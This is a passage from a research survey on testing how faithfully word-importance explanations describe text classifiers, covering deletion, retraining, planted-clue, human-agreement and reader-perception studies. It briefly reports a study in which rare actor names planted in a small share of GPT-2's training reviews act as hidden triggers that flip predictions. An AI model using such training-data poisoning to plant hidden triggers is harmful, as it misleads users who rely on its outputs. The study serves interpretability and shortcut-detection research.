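| SST-2 | BERT's guess | **0.4922** | 0.5065 |
| SNLI | deletion | 0.3912 | **0.2506** |
| SNLI | BERT's guess | **0.2816** | 0.3328 |

Each method scored best when the test removed words the same way the method did. The same methods scored best on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the substitutes, so this result isn't specific to one language model.

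No other ranking can beat leave-one-out on the first deletion, as with comprehensiveness for a single word. The first deletion matters a lot because a 20-word review allows only four. The version that uses BERT's guesses shares a weakness with input marginalisation. If BERT guesses the original word, the replacement changes nothing, so a method that ranks predictable words low avoids using its first few places on words that may not change.

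Kim and colleagues reported numbers only for the BERT version of the test, on SST-2, and did not include leave-one-out with plain deletion among their baselines. Pham and colleagues reproduced their result but dispute its meaning. They argue that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and similar measures have the same bias in principle.

Two tests can disagree even when the removal operation is fixed. Suppose a model assigns the review "Funny, charming, hardly slow" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "funny" and another highlights "hardly".

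| Highlighted word | Probability if only it stays | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability if only it goes | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.94 | **0.01** | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| hardly | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | **0.25** |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when someone alters the input. They conclude that anyone choosing a test needs to justify the choice by what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. The advice is sensible for a lender, who knows what the notice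 is for, but less useful to someone publishing a new explanation method for general use.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that the results of a deletion test depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them and which class the test follows.

Researchers still rely on deletion tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with LIME and occlusion using four tests, one of which is a deletion test. Occlusion is similar to leave-one-out, but it masks each word instead of deleting it.

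A raw deletion score also needs a baseline. In a further experiment, Basu and Chakraborty deleted steps from a model's written reasoning and compared the scores with those for random sets of the same number of steps. On a set of commonsense questions, the steps ranked highest for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a high comprehensiveness of 0.95, but they scored higher than only 19% of the random sets, because removing almost any steps ruined the answer. Comparison with random sets reveals this general damage, but a method that deletes words in the same way as the test still has an advantage.

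### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input with a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a model and compute importance scores for every training and test example.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each example, say 10%, with an uninformative value.
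3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training examples, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test examples.

The lower the new model's accuracy, the better the explanation. The new model has learned from damaged examples, so they no longer surprise it.

Retraining makes a large difference on photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's loss therefore came from its unfamiliarity with damaged pictures. They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the useless ones first. Removing features in that order made accuracy fall quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12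 useless features were gone.

Pham and colleagues applied this test to SST-2, training five new classifiers for each entry in the table. The starting accuracy was 92.62%. Their LIME variant, "LIME with BERT", fills the gaps left by LIME's deletions with BERT's most likely words.

| Top-ranked words deleted | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| Input marginalisation | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 |
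| LIME | 75.51 | 75.30 | 77.45 |
| LIME with BERT | 73.99 | 72.22 | 70.82 |
| Random words | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |

Leave-one-out and input marginalisation are about equally good, and both are far better than chance. The difference between them at 10% is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it was the only significant one of six comparisons, including three in which BERT replaced the words, and one such result in six is not very surprising. So the large gaps in the deletion tests almost disappeared once the classifiers were trained on the damaged text.

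### Two more checks, and a different result for LIME

A faithful score should change when the classifier does. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer and found that scores on SNLI changed by an average of 0.26 with leave-one-out and 0.16 with input marginalisation, although the two methods' scores had been equally large beforehand. On SST-2, scores changed sign 71% of the time with leave-one-out and 62% with input marginalisation. These percentages are harder to interpret, because two unrelated sets of scores would differ in sign about half the time if both signs were equally common.

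Leave-one-out also agreed better than input marginalisation with the words annotators had marked, though such agreement measures only plausibility. The score was the number of words marked by both the method and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. On film reviews it was 0.28 for leave-one-out and 0.24 for input marginalisation, and on MultiRC it was 0.09 and 0.04. Input marginalisation had higher precision on film reviews, so it marked fewer wrong words but missed more of the right ones.

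BERT's substitutes did help LIME. The variant that used them had lower accuracy after retraining in every column of the table, by up to 6.6 points. The test deleted words outright, as ordinary LIME does, so the gain can't come from the variant and the test removing words in the same way. Pham and colleagues attribute the different outcome to how much damage the deletions do. Deleting one word lowered the classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 3.5 points, while LIME's deletions, which remove about half the words, lowered it by 16.4 points. Natural substitutes therefore have much more damage to repair in LIME than when only one word is deleted.

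The variant had no such support from the comparison with annotators' choices, where it agreed slightly less than ordinary LIME did (0.317 against 0.319). The two tests also give opposite rankings of LIME and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is clearly better after retraining with 20% or 30% of the words deleted, but LIME agrees better with annotators (0.32 against 0.28).

### A test of a different model

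A drawback of retraining is that the final step measures the accuracy of a new model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. The result is harder to interpret when accuracy does not fall. Suppose a classifier relies on "Diane", but "Lane" always occurs with it. A faithful explanation highlights "Diane", but after that word is deleted, the new classifier learns to use "Lane" instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the explanation appears to have highlighted an unimportant word even though it was correct.

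Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with this by recomputing importance after each retraining. They masked the top 10% of words, retrained, computed new importance scores with the new model, masked the next 10%, and so on. In the example, the second round would find "Lane". A further drawback is that the later scores explain the retrained models, not the first one. Madsen and colleagues state that their test evaluates an architecture on a task, not a particular trained model.

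They summarise each run in one number, the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the explanation, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. If accuracy were 80% with random masking, 65% with the explanation and 50% with everything masked, the result at that point would be 15/30, or 50%. Negative values mean the explanation did worse than random masking.

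The table gives some of the results for two methods. The first measures how sensitive the output is to each word by the length of that word's gradient vector, and the second is integrated gradients.

| Task | Network | Gradient length | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | recurrent | 7.6% | 37.8% |
| Film reviews (SST) | RoBERTa | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| SNLI | recurrent | 18.7% | −13.9% |
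| SNLI | RoBERTa | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Artificial reasoning (bAbI-3) | recurrent | 73.0% | 25.9% |
| Artificial reasoning (bAbI-3) | RoBERTa | 34.0% | −27.9% |

Neither method is consistently better. On SNLI, integrated gradients did worse than random with the recurrent network but was the best method tested with RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all models and tasks.

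Masking can also reveal the label to the new classifier. If an explanation correctly marks "bad" as evidence for a negative label, the test removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The classifier can then learn that "bad" means positive. This makes good explanations look worse than they are, and it may be why accuracy for LIME rose from 75.30% to 77.45% in the SST-2 table as more words were masked.

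Bad explanations can also score well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example in which two features are independent coin tosses and the label is equal to the first. Half of the models use the first feature and half use the second, and a perfect explanation names the one in use. Removing the feature it names destroys the information about the label only half the time. If an explanation always names the first feature, removing that feature destroys the information every time, so the explanation gets a better score even though it reveals nothing about the model.

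In experiments on photographs, Song and colleagues found that blurring the map of importance scores improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. This is apparently because deleting connected patches removes more of an object than deleting scattered pixels. They didn't test text, but a fixed list of words such as "great" and "awful" might do well there for a similar reason, since deleting those words removes much of the sentiment whatever the classifier relied on.

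### Planting the answer

Another kind of test avoids both deletion and retraining after the fact by making sure that researchers know what the model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up words to the training data as clues to the label, then checked whether explanations ranked those words first. They planted three kinds of clue:

- Single word: one made-up word means positive and another means negative.
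- Word in context: the same words count only if a third made-up word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both words are present, and their order determines the label.

The extra examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-word clues, the researchers also put one of the words into some ordinary reviews without changing those reviews' labels, so that neither word was enough by itself to determine the label.

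A model may not learn a planted clue, so the models were tested on new examples whose labels followed the clue. Every model trained with clues was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which shows that nothing else in those examples indicated the label.

The table shows precision on short film reviews. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranked words that were clue words. LIME used 3,000 damaged texts, in which an unknown-word token replaced each deleted word.

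| Network | Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Gradient shortcut | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent | Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Gradient shortcut | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient shortcut worked well on recurrent networks, the kind Feng and colleagues used it on, but on BERT it usually missed the deciding word even when a single word decided the label. This is a strong reason not to use it in place of real deletions in transformers. The comparison did not include full leave-one-out.

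LIME had lower precision on average when it deleted words than when it replaced them with a token. The unknown-word token mostly worked better than BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. This fits the evidence that methods of removing words work better when they are familiar to the model.

On film reviews, the planted-clue and retraining tests favour different methods. Gradient length found nearly every planted clue in BERT, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline found 29% of the single-word clues. In the retraining test with RoBERTa, integrated gradients with the same baseline did best. The tests used different models, and they also measure different things. Planted clues test which method finds a single decisive rule, while retraining tests which method removes the most information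 about sentiment from a whole dataset.

Sarpong and Commey value planted clues because they let researchers know what the model relies on, which annotators' markings can't do. But researchers know this only for the clue itself. Madsen and colleagues consider planted clues the most valid of the alternatives they discuss, but warn that a model may behave quite differently on examples without one. A method that finds one decisive made-up word may still do badly on a review with several mild compliments.

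### Weaker and more natural clues

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used clues that could appear in real reviews. They put one actor's name into positive training reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, replacing the original actor with the "negative" one lowered accuracy on positive test reviews from 84% to 54%. Inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points when it appeared in 0.1% of the training data.

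Such clues are more realistic, but it is less certain how an explanation should rank them. A made-up word that decides every label should rank first in every explanation. A name that changes only some predictions clearly matters, but nobody knows whether it should rank above "boring" in a particular review.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to look for clues that nobody planted. The method takes examples where a suspicious clue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the clue's usual label more often there than when the clue is absent. This could show that a classifier is more likely to label a negative film review positive if it mentions Diane Lane. This check is only a first screening, because reviews that mention her may share other features, and the method then generates altered texts for the clues that pass.

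Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, extended tests with known answers from words to GPT-2's internal features. They made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits: adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They tested whether SHAP could identify the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for added sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. They attribute the lower score to deletions spreading their effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out.

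The same study compared attribution methods with the measured effects of changing individual features. In the non-linear version of the experiment, SHAP and two gradient methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none above 0.28 with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

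## Comparing scores with the words people mark as evidence

Agreement between methods proves little, so researchers also compare scores with an outside standard, most often the words that people mark as evidence for a label. Agreement with these words measures plausibility, but many studies treat it as a measure of overall quality, a broader claim that needs separate justification.

### How people mark words

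The largest collection is e-SNLI, which adds markings to the sentence pairs of SNLI. In one pair labelled as a contradiction, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". People marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used e-SNLI and two other datasets, in which people marked very different shares of the text.

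| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 |
| Tweets, for sentiment | 20.5 | 10.0 |

For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues converted the datasets to a common format and added annotations to many of them. In some datasets, people marked only whole sentences, which is little help in checking the scores of individual words.

SST has phrase labels instead. Crowd workers rated the phrases of each review from very negative to very positive, and researchers can treat the strongly rated phrases as evidence. But the workers rated phrases out of context. Someone who sees "unfaithful" alone will probably rate it negative, although in the Diane Lane review it is a film title.

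The instructions people are given could also decide whether leave-one-out appears to agree with them. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) collected new markings for two sentiment datasets and for CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. For sentiment, people were asked to mark all the words that showed evidence for their chosen label. For CoS-E, they were asked to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer, which amounts to imagining leave-one-out. With "Funny, charming", someone looking for evidence would mark both words. Someone who took the removal instruction literally might mark neither, because either word alone is enough to show that the review is positive. Jakobsen and colleagues hoped the removal wording would lead people to mark few words, but people marked 33% of the words in CoS-E and 30% to 32% in the sentiment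 data.

People mark different words even when given the same instructions. *LiTEx* (2025) gave two annotators 201 e-SNLI items with the label and a written explanation, and asked them to highlight the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights overlapped by 0.889, where 1 means identical, but overlapped with the original e-SNLI highlights by only 0.659 and 0.712. People disagree more on harder material. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reports low agreement between two legal experts who marked evidence in 76 pairings of a human rights case with an article of the European Convention. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had three people mark evidence for and against claims about the climate. Their average agreement was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

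A list of marked words also doesn't show how they support the label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes an item for which three annotators marked the same words, "simile" and "metaphor", but each chose a different label.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A warm and often hilarious comedy" positive, and an annotator marks "warm" and "hilarious" as evidence. The leave-one-out scores in this example are invented.

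| Rank | Word | Score | Marked? | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hilarious | 0.30 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | comedy | 0.12 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | warm | 0.08 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | often | 0.03 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | and | 0.01 | no | 2/5 |
| 6 | a | 0.00 | no | 2/6 |

Precision is the share of highlighted words that people marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the explanation highlights. If people marked two words and the explanation highlights its top two, with one word in common, precision and recall are both 1/2. So is F1, which combines them. Intersection over union divides the number of words that are both highlighted and marked by the number that are at least one of these, which gives 1/3.

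Average precision doesn't require a cut-off. It is the average of the precision values at the rank of each marked word. If a text has two marked words, ranked first and third, its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all texts. Average precision is also a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the list of highlighted words gets longer.

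Another measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word outranks a randomly chosen unmarked one. In the example, this happens in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the area is 0.875. A random ranking gets about 0.5 on any dataset.

Average precision has no such fixed baseline. A random ranking of this short review gets 0.53 on average. In Atanasova and colleagues' data, random scores got 0.297 on e-SNLI, 0.079 on film reviews, and 0.573 on tweets, in which people had marked about half the words. A result of 0.6 is therefore good on e-SNLI but poor on tweets.

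The result also depends on how researchers combine several annotators' marks. Suppose a second person marks only "hilarious" and a third marks "hilarious" and "comedy". If a word needs a majority to count as evidence, only "hilarious" counts, and the precision of the top two words is 0.5. If one vote is enough, the precision is 1.

### Where the methods fall

Atanasova and colleagues compared explanation methods on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, training five copies of each. The table gives mean average precision for BERT. Their version of leave-one-out replaces the removed token with one whose value is zero.

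| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |

Leave-one-out did best of the three removal methods on e-SNLI but was close to chance on film reviews, probably because long reviews contain a lot of redundant praise or criticism.

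The last two rows both use the products that the gradient shortcut adds up for each word. The second-to-last row averages them, which ranks words exactly as the shortcut does, while the last row uses the length of the vector they form. These two rows differ more on e-SNLI than any two of the removal methods do.

Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between words, but whether the sign is kept probably matters more. Standard software drops the sign of plain gradients before averaging, and for them averaging did as well as length (0.614 and 0.615). For gradient × input, the software keeps the sign. A length is never negative, so a word that pushes strongly against the label ranks as high as one that supports it just as strongly. If people marked that word, ignoring its direction raises the agreement score but makes the explanation less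 informative. The low scores of the gradient shortcut also fit its failure to find planted clues in BERT.

Agreement and deletion tests can rank methods differently. With the convolutional network on tweets, Shapley values agreed slightly better with people than the length of gradient × input did (0.789 against 0.774). But when Atanasova and colleagues masked the top-ranked words, Shapley values did far worse, at 64.7 against 35.9, where lower is better and random scores got 56.5. A result worse than random is hard to explain, and may be due as much to the masking test as to Shapley values.

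In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), crowd workers instead saw a text with its top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what a small neural network had predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct. They made 8,100 guesses about film reviews and 7,200 about newsgroup posts on Christianity or atheism. The table compares their accuracy with the average fall in the network's confidence as the top ten words are deleted one by one.

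| Method | Fall, film reviews | Correct guesses | Fall, posts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |

Both measures easily separate real explanations from random words, but neither consistently separates the best three methods. For individual explanations, the two measures are only loosely related. On film reviews the network misclassified, their correlation was 0.29 for one class and 0.37 for the other. On correctly classified reviews, it was about 0.15, probably because workers could guess the answer by reading the review. For one group of correctly classified posts, the correlation was −0.16.

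### Newer comparisons

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, propose a version of LIME in which a language model fills the gaps left by deleted words with fluent text. They tested it on BERT classifiers, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive social media posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The table gives the area under the ROC curve. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing groups of words together.

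| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to the broken text that deletion produces. But uninformative scores would give about 0.5, and LIME's gave 0.255. This means unmarked words outranked marked ones about three times out of four, so the scores were informative but reversed.

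Explaining the wrong class would have this effect. LIME's published software explains class number 1 unless the user chooses another. In the usual numbering, class 1 is "grammatical" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, the two classes that Mihaila and colleagues left out. In SST-2 it is "positive", which is the right class for half of the texts, so the result would be near 0.5. If this is what happened, LIME's true figures would be about 0.75 on CoLA and 0.66 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM's. The reported improvements over LIME, of 34% to 135%, therefore need checking.

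*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that LIME's top words overlapped best with the words people marked in posts that mix Hindi and English, with an F1 of 0.45. Yet removing those top words lowered the model's confidence only a little.

Brandl and Eberle asked four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then pick out the words that justified each answer. The kappa agreement between the models' selections and people's was mostly 0.4 to 0.6 on English film reviews, 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour, depending on the type of abuse, and 0.12 to 0.24 on climate claims. The climate scores seem less poor given that the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.36.

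Gradient-based scores for the same models were often highest for tokens that no annotator would mark, such as the special token that opens every input or the name of a news agency. These tokens may well matter to the model's computation, so the scores could be faithful and still have very low plausibility.

Brandl and Eberle found that masking the words the models had selected themselves lowered the probability of the right answer faster at first than masking words in the order of their gradient-based scores. But they had sorted each selection using the actual effect of masking its words, which the gradient-based rankings did not use. When they masked the selected words in random order, the effect was weaker.

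### Whose evidence?

If people disagree about the evidence, an explanation may match one group better than another. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 annotators in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). They compared the groups' markings with attention-based and gradient-based explanations of 16 transformers, using only texts whose label the groups agreed on. The groups differed systematically in the words they marked, and the models generally matched older and white annotators best. Agreement with people did not rise with model size and, if anything, fell, although the larger models were slightly more accurate. The researchers excluded people whose stated ethnicity differed from their recruitment profile. This happened often with Latino participants who also identified as white, so the groups overlap less than they do in the population.

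In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) studied the groups that hateful posts target, not the groups that annotators belong to. They scored words in HateXplain posts with integrated gradients and SHAP, and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure agreement with the words annotators marked. With BERT and integrated gradients, agreement was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. This difference of 0.11 is larger than the 0.08 that the paper's summary gives as the largest gap.

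They then trained RoBERTa in four ways. One addition trained the model to predict which words people had marked. Another, adversarial training, penalised the model when a second classifier could detect the targeted group from RoBERTa's representations.

| Training | Agreement | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and marked words | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and adversarial training | 0.56 | 0.036 |
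| All three | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on marked words raised agreement but hardly narrowed the gap, which shrank mainly with adversarial training. The evidence for even this modest benefit is weak. In an appendix, Talukdar and colleagues report an agreement of 0.55 and a gap of 0.061 for what should be the same model, trained on labels and marked words, and neither figure is better than with labels only. They also list a single random seed, and the two smallest groups have only about 1,300 entries each, so a change of 0.006 could easily be chance.

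An older study, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), tested readers' opinions more directly. It trained a convolutional network to attend to marked passages, and people judged that this network's explanations supported its decisions better than the explanations from a network without this training.

Better agreement after such training could mean that the classifier now uses better evidence, or that the network has separately learned to recognise the words people mark. Either is possible in the design of Talukdar and colleagues, where one part of the network predicts the label and another predicts the markings, both from the same internal representation. Testing the classifier on texts where a shortcut contradicts the marked words would help to show which has happened.

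### Does agreement show that an explanation is faithful?

Judging an explanation by its agreement with people assumes that the classifier relies on the words people would mark. A classifier might do so in 70 of 100 reviews and rely on actors' names in the other 30. A perfectly faithful explanation would then match people's marks in 70 reviews. A fixed list of sentiment words, the same for every classifier, might match them in 95 and so win a competition judged by agreement.

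Nguyen found real cases in which an accurate explanation misled people because the classifier relied on unexpected words. One email came from the atheism newsgroup, but the network confidently assigned it to Christianity. The highlighted words, which included "thanks", "question", "seminary" and "proofs", were all more common in the Christianity group, and deleting a few of them changed the prediction. The explanation had therefore correctly identified what the network used, but the workers guessed "atheism". Another explanation highlighted "quentin" and "clint", names that the network had learned to associate with favourable film reviews, and most workers again guessed wrongly.

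Jacovi and Goldberg object to using marked words as the standard. They argue that these words reflect what people think a model should do, so the evaluation moves from faithfulness towards plausibility. They also want faithfulness tests to cover wrong predictions as well as right ones. Marked words are of little use for wrong predictions, because annotators marked evidence for a label the model didn't choose. The comparisons above mostly avoid this problem. Mihaila and colleagues left out wrong predictions, and Atanasova and colleagues explained the correct label even when the model had predicted another.

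Low agreement is also ambiguous. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) lists three possible causes: a poor explanation, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. The words annotators mark may also be justifications produced after the decision, rather than a record of how they reasoned. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice and people gave convincing reasons for something they hadn't chosen.

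Agreement can still be a useful check, because leave-one-out uses only the classifier's outputs and no information about which words people would mark. If it ranks marked words far above chance, the classifier must be treating those words differently from the rest. The match could still come from something trivial, such as word position, but researchers can test this by explaining a network with random weights.

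Atanasova and colleagues ran this control. On e-SNLI, leave-one-out scored 0.537 for trained BERT and 0.292 for an untrained copy, which is no better than random scores, so its agreement with people came from what BERT had learned. For the recurrent network, gradient lengths scored 0.502 after training and 0.410 before it, so about half of their advantage over random scores was there before the network had learned anything. The untrained network's gradients even agreed with people better than leave-one-out did on the same network after training (0.358). Anyone who judged explanations by agreement alone would therefore prefer an explanation of random weights to an explanation of a working classifier.

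This defence shows only that the classifier responds to many of the words people consider important. It doesn't show that a method with a score of 0.62 is more faithful than one with 0.54. It also doesn't apply to methods that get information about human judgement from a source other than the classifier. In LIME-LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the replacement text, the procedure favours masking strong sentiment words, and the developers refined the prompts using example markings. Some of the agreement with people could therefore come from Claude and the prompts, regardless of which words BERT relies on. Explanations of networks trained on marked words have the same problem.

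Disagreement may be more useful than agreement because it shows a developer what to test. If an explanation ranks an actor's name first, the developer can replace it with another name and run the classifier again. If the prediction changes, the explanation correctly highlighted the name and the classifier needs fixing. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation is suspect. An explanation that highlights "hilarious", a word people would also mark, gives the developer no reason to run that test, even if the classifier relied on the actor's name.

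## What people understand when they read the highlighted words

A developer who sees an actor's name highlighted needs to read the highlight correctly to test the right word. Overlap with human-marked words can't show whether readers do this, because it compares a heatmap with the words people would have chosen, not with what they think the colours mean. When researchers asked readers directly, they mostly understood the colours, but irrelevant details such as word length also affected their answers.

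### Rating one coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English reviews each. Every word had a shade of red behind it, and the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review had been to the model. The shades were random, and there was no model. Long and short words were equally likely to be dark, so if long words got higher ratings at the same shade, the difference had to come from the readers.

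The analysis treats a rating as the sum of several smooth curves, one for each factor, and allows for workers who give high or low ratings in general. Colour mattered by far the most. Its F statistic, which measures how clearly a factor stands out from the noise, was 729, and no other single factor reached 5. Five others still had statistically significant effects:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell.
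- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings rose as the session went on.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- At the same shade, a word got a lower rating if more of the other words were darker.

Longer words have larger blocks of colour behind them, which may explain the effect of word length. The effect of meaning suggests that workers partly answered the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves. One worker rated a red full stop only 3, unsure why punctuation would matter.

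Schuff and colleagues count all of this as distortion. That seems a little harsh on the worker with the full stop, who may have doubted the explanation rather than misread it. But the habit is a problem for anyone using explanations to find a classifier's faults, because readers will discount highlighted punctuation even when the classifier really does rely on it.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, allows a rough estimate of how many points a factor adds to a rating, which F statistics don't show. When the shade was the same, a word in full capitals scored 1.9 units higher than a lower-case word on the scale underlying the ratings, where one rating point is about 1.7 units wide on average. Full capitals therefore added about one point out of seven, though with a large margin of error, and a capital first letter added about a quarter of a point.

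### The word next door

In Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, the same team asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" looks. People again rated one word in each of 150 sentences from 1 to 7, this time with sentences from Wikipedia. The analysis covered 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values for a real language model. It separated neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word, like "New" and "York", from neighbours that don't. These are the p-values for the effect of each kind of neighbour:

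| Neighbour | Random colours | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | 0.038 | 0.49 |
| Left, not in the phrase | 0.002 | 0.37 |
| Right, same phrase | 0.578 | 0.01 |
| Right, not in the phrase | 0.049 | 0.06 |

With random colours, a darker left neighbour in the same phrase made a moderately coloured word look more important, while darker neighbours outside the phrase made it look less important by comparison. When the colours showed SHAP values, only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect, and whether they made the word look more or less important depended on how dark the word itself was.

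No row has a p-value below 0.05 in both columns. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random colours don't. The SHAP experiment also had fewer people. After correcting for four tests per experiment, only the p-values of 0.002 and 0.01 remain significant. So neighbours probably matter, but these results don't show whether a dark "Diane" makes "Lane" look more or less important. The F statistics for neighbours were small, at most 1.5, compared with 581 for colour in the experiment with random colours.

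Together the two papers report five experiments with ordinary coloured words. The table shows which factors had a significant effect in each.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Place in the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
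| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank among the shades | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Capitals | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Word length is the only one of these factors that had an effect every time. Position in the sentence had an effect only in German. The text of the 2023 paper lists capitals among the effects that remained with SHAP values, but its table gives them a p-value of 0.71.

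### Bars instead of colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies on 60 new participants, who saw 50 reviews with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a small bar for each word instead of a colour.

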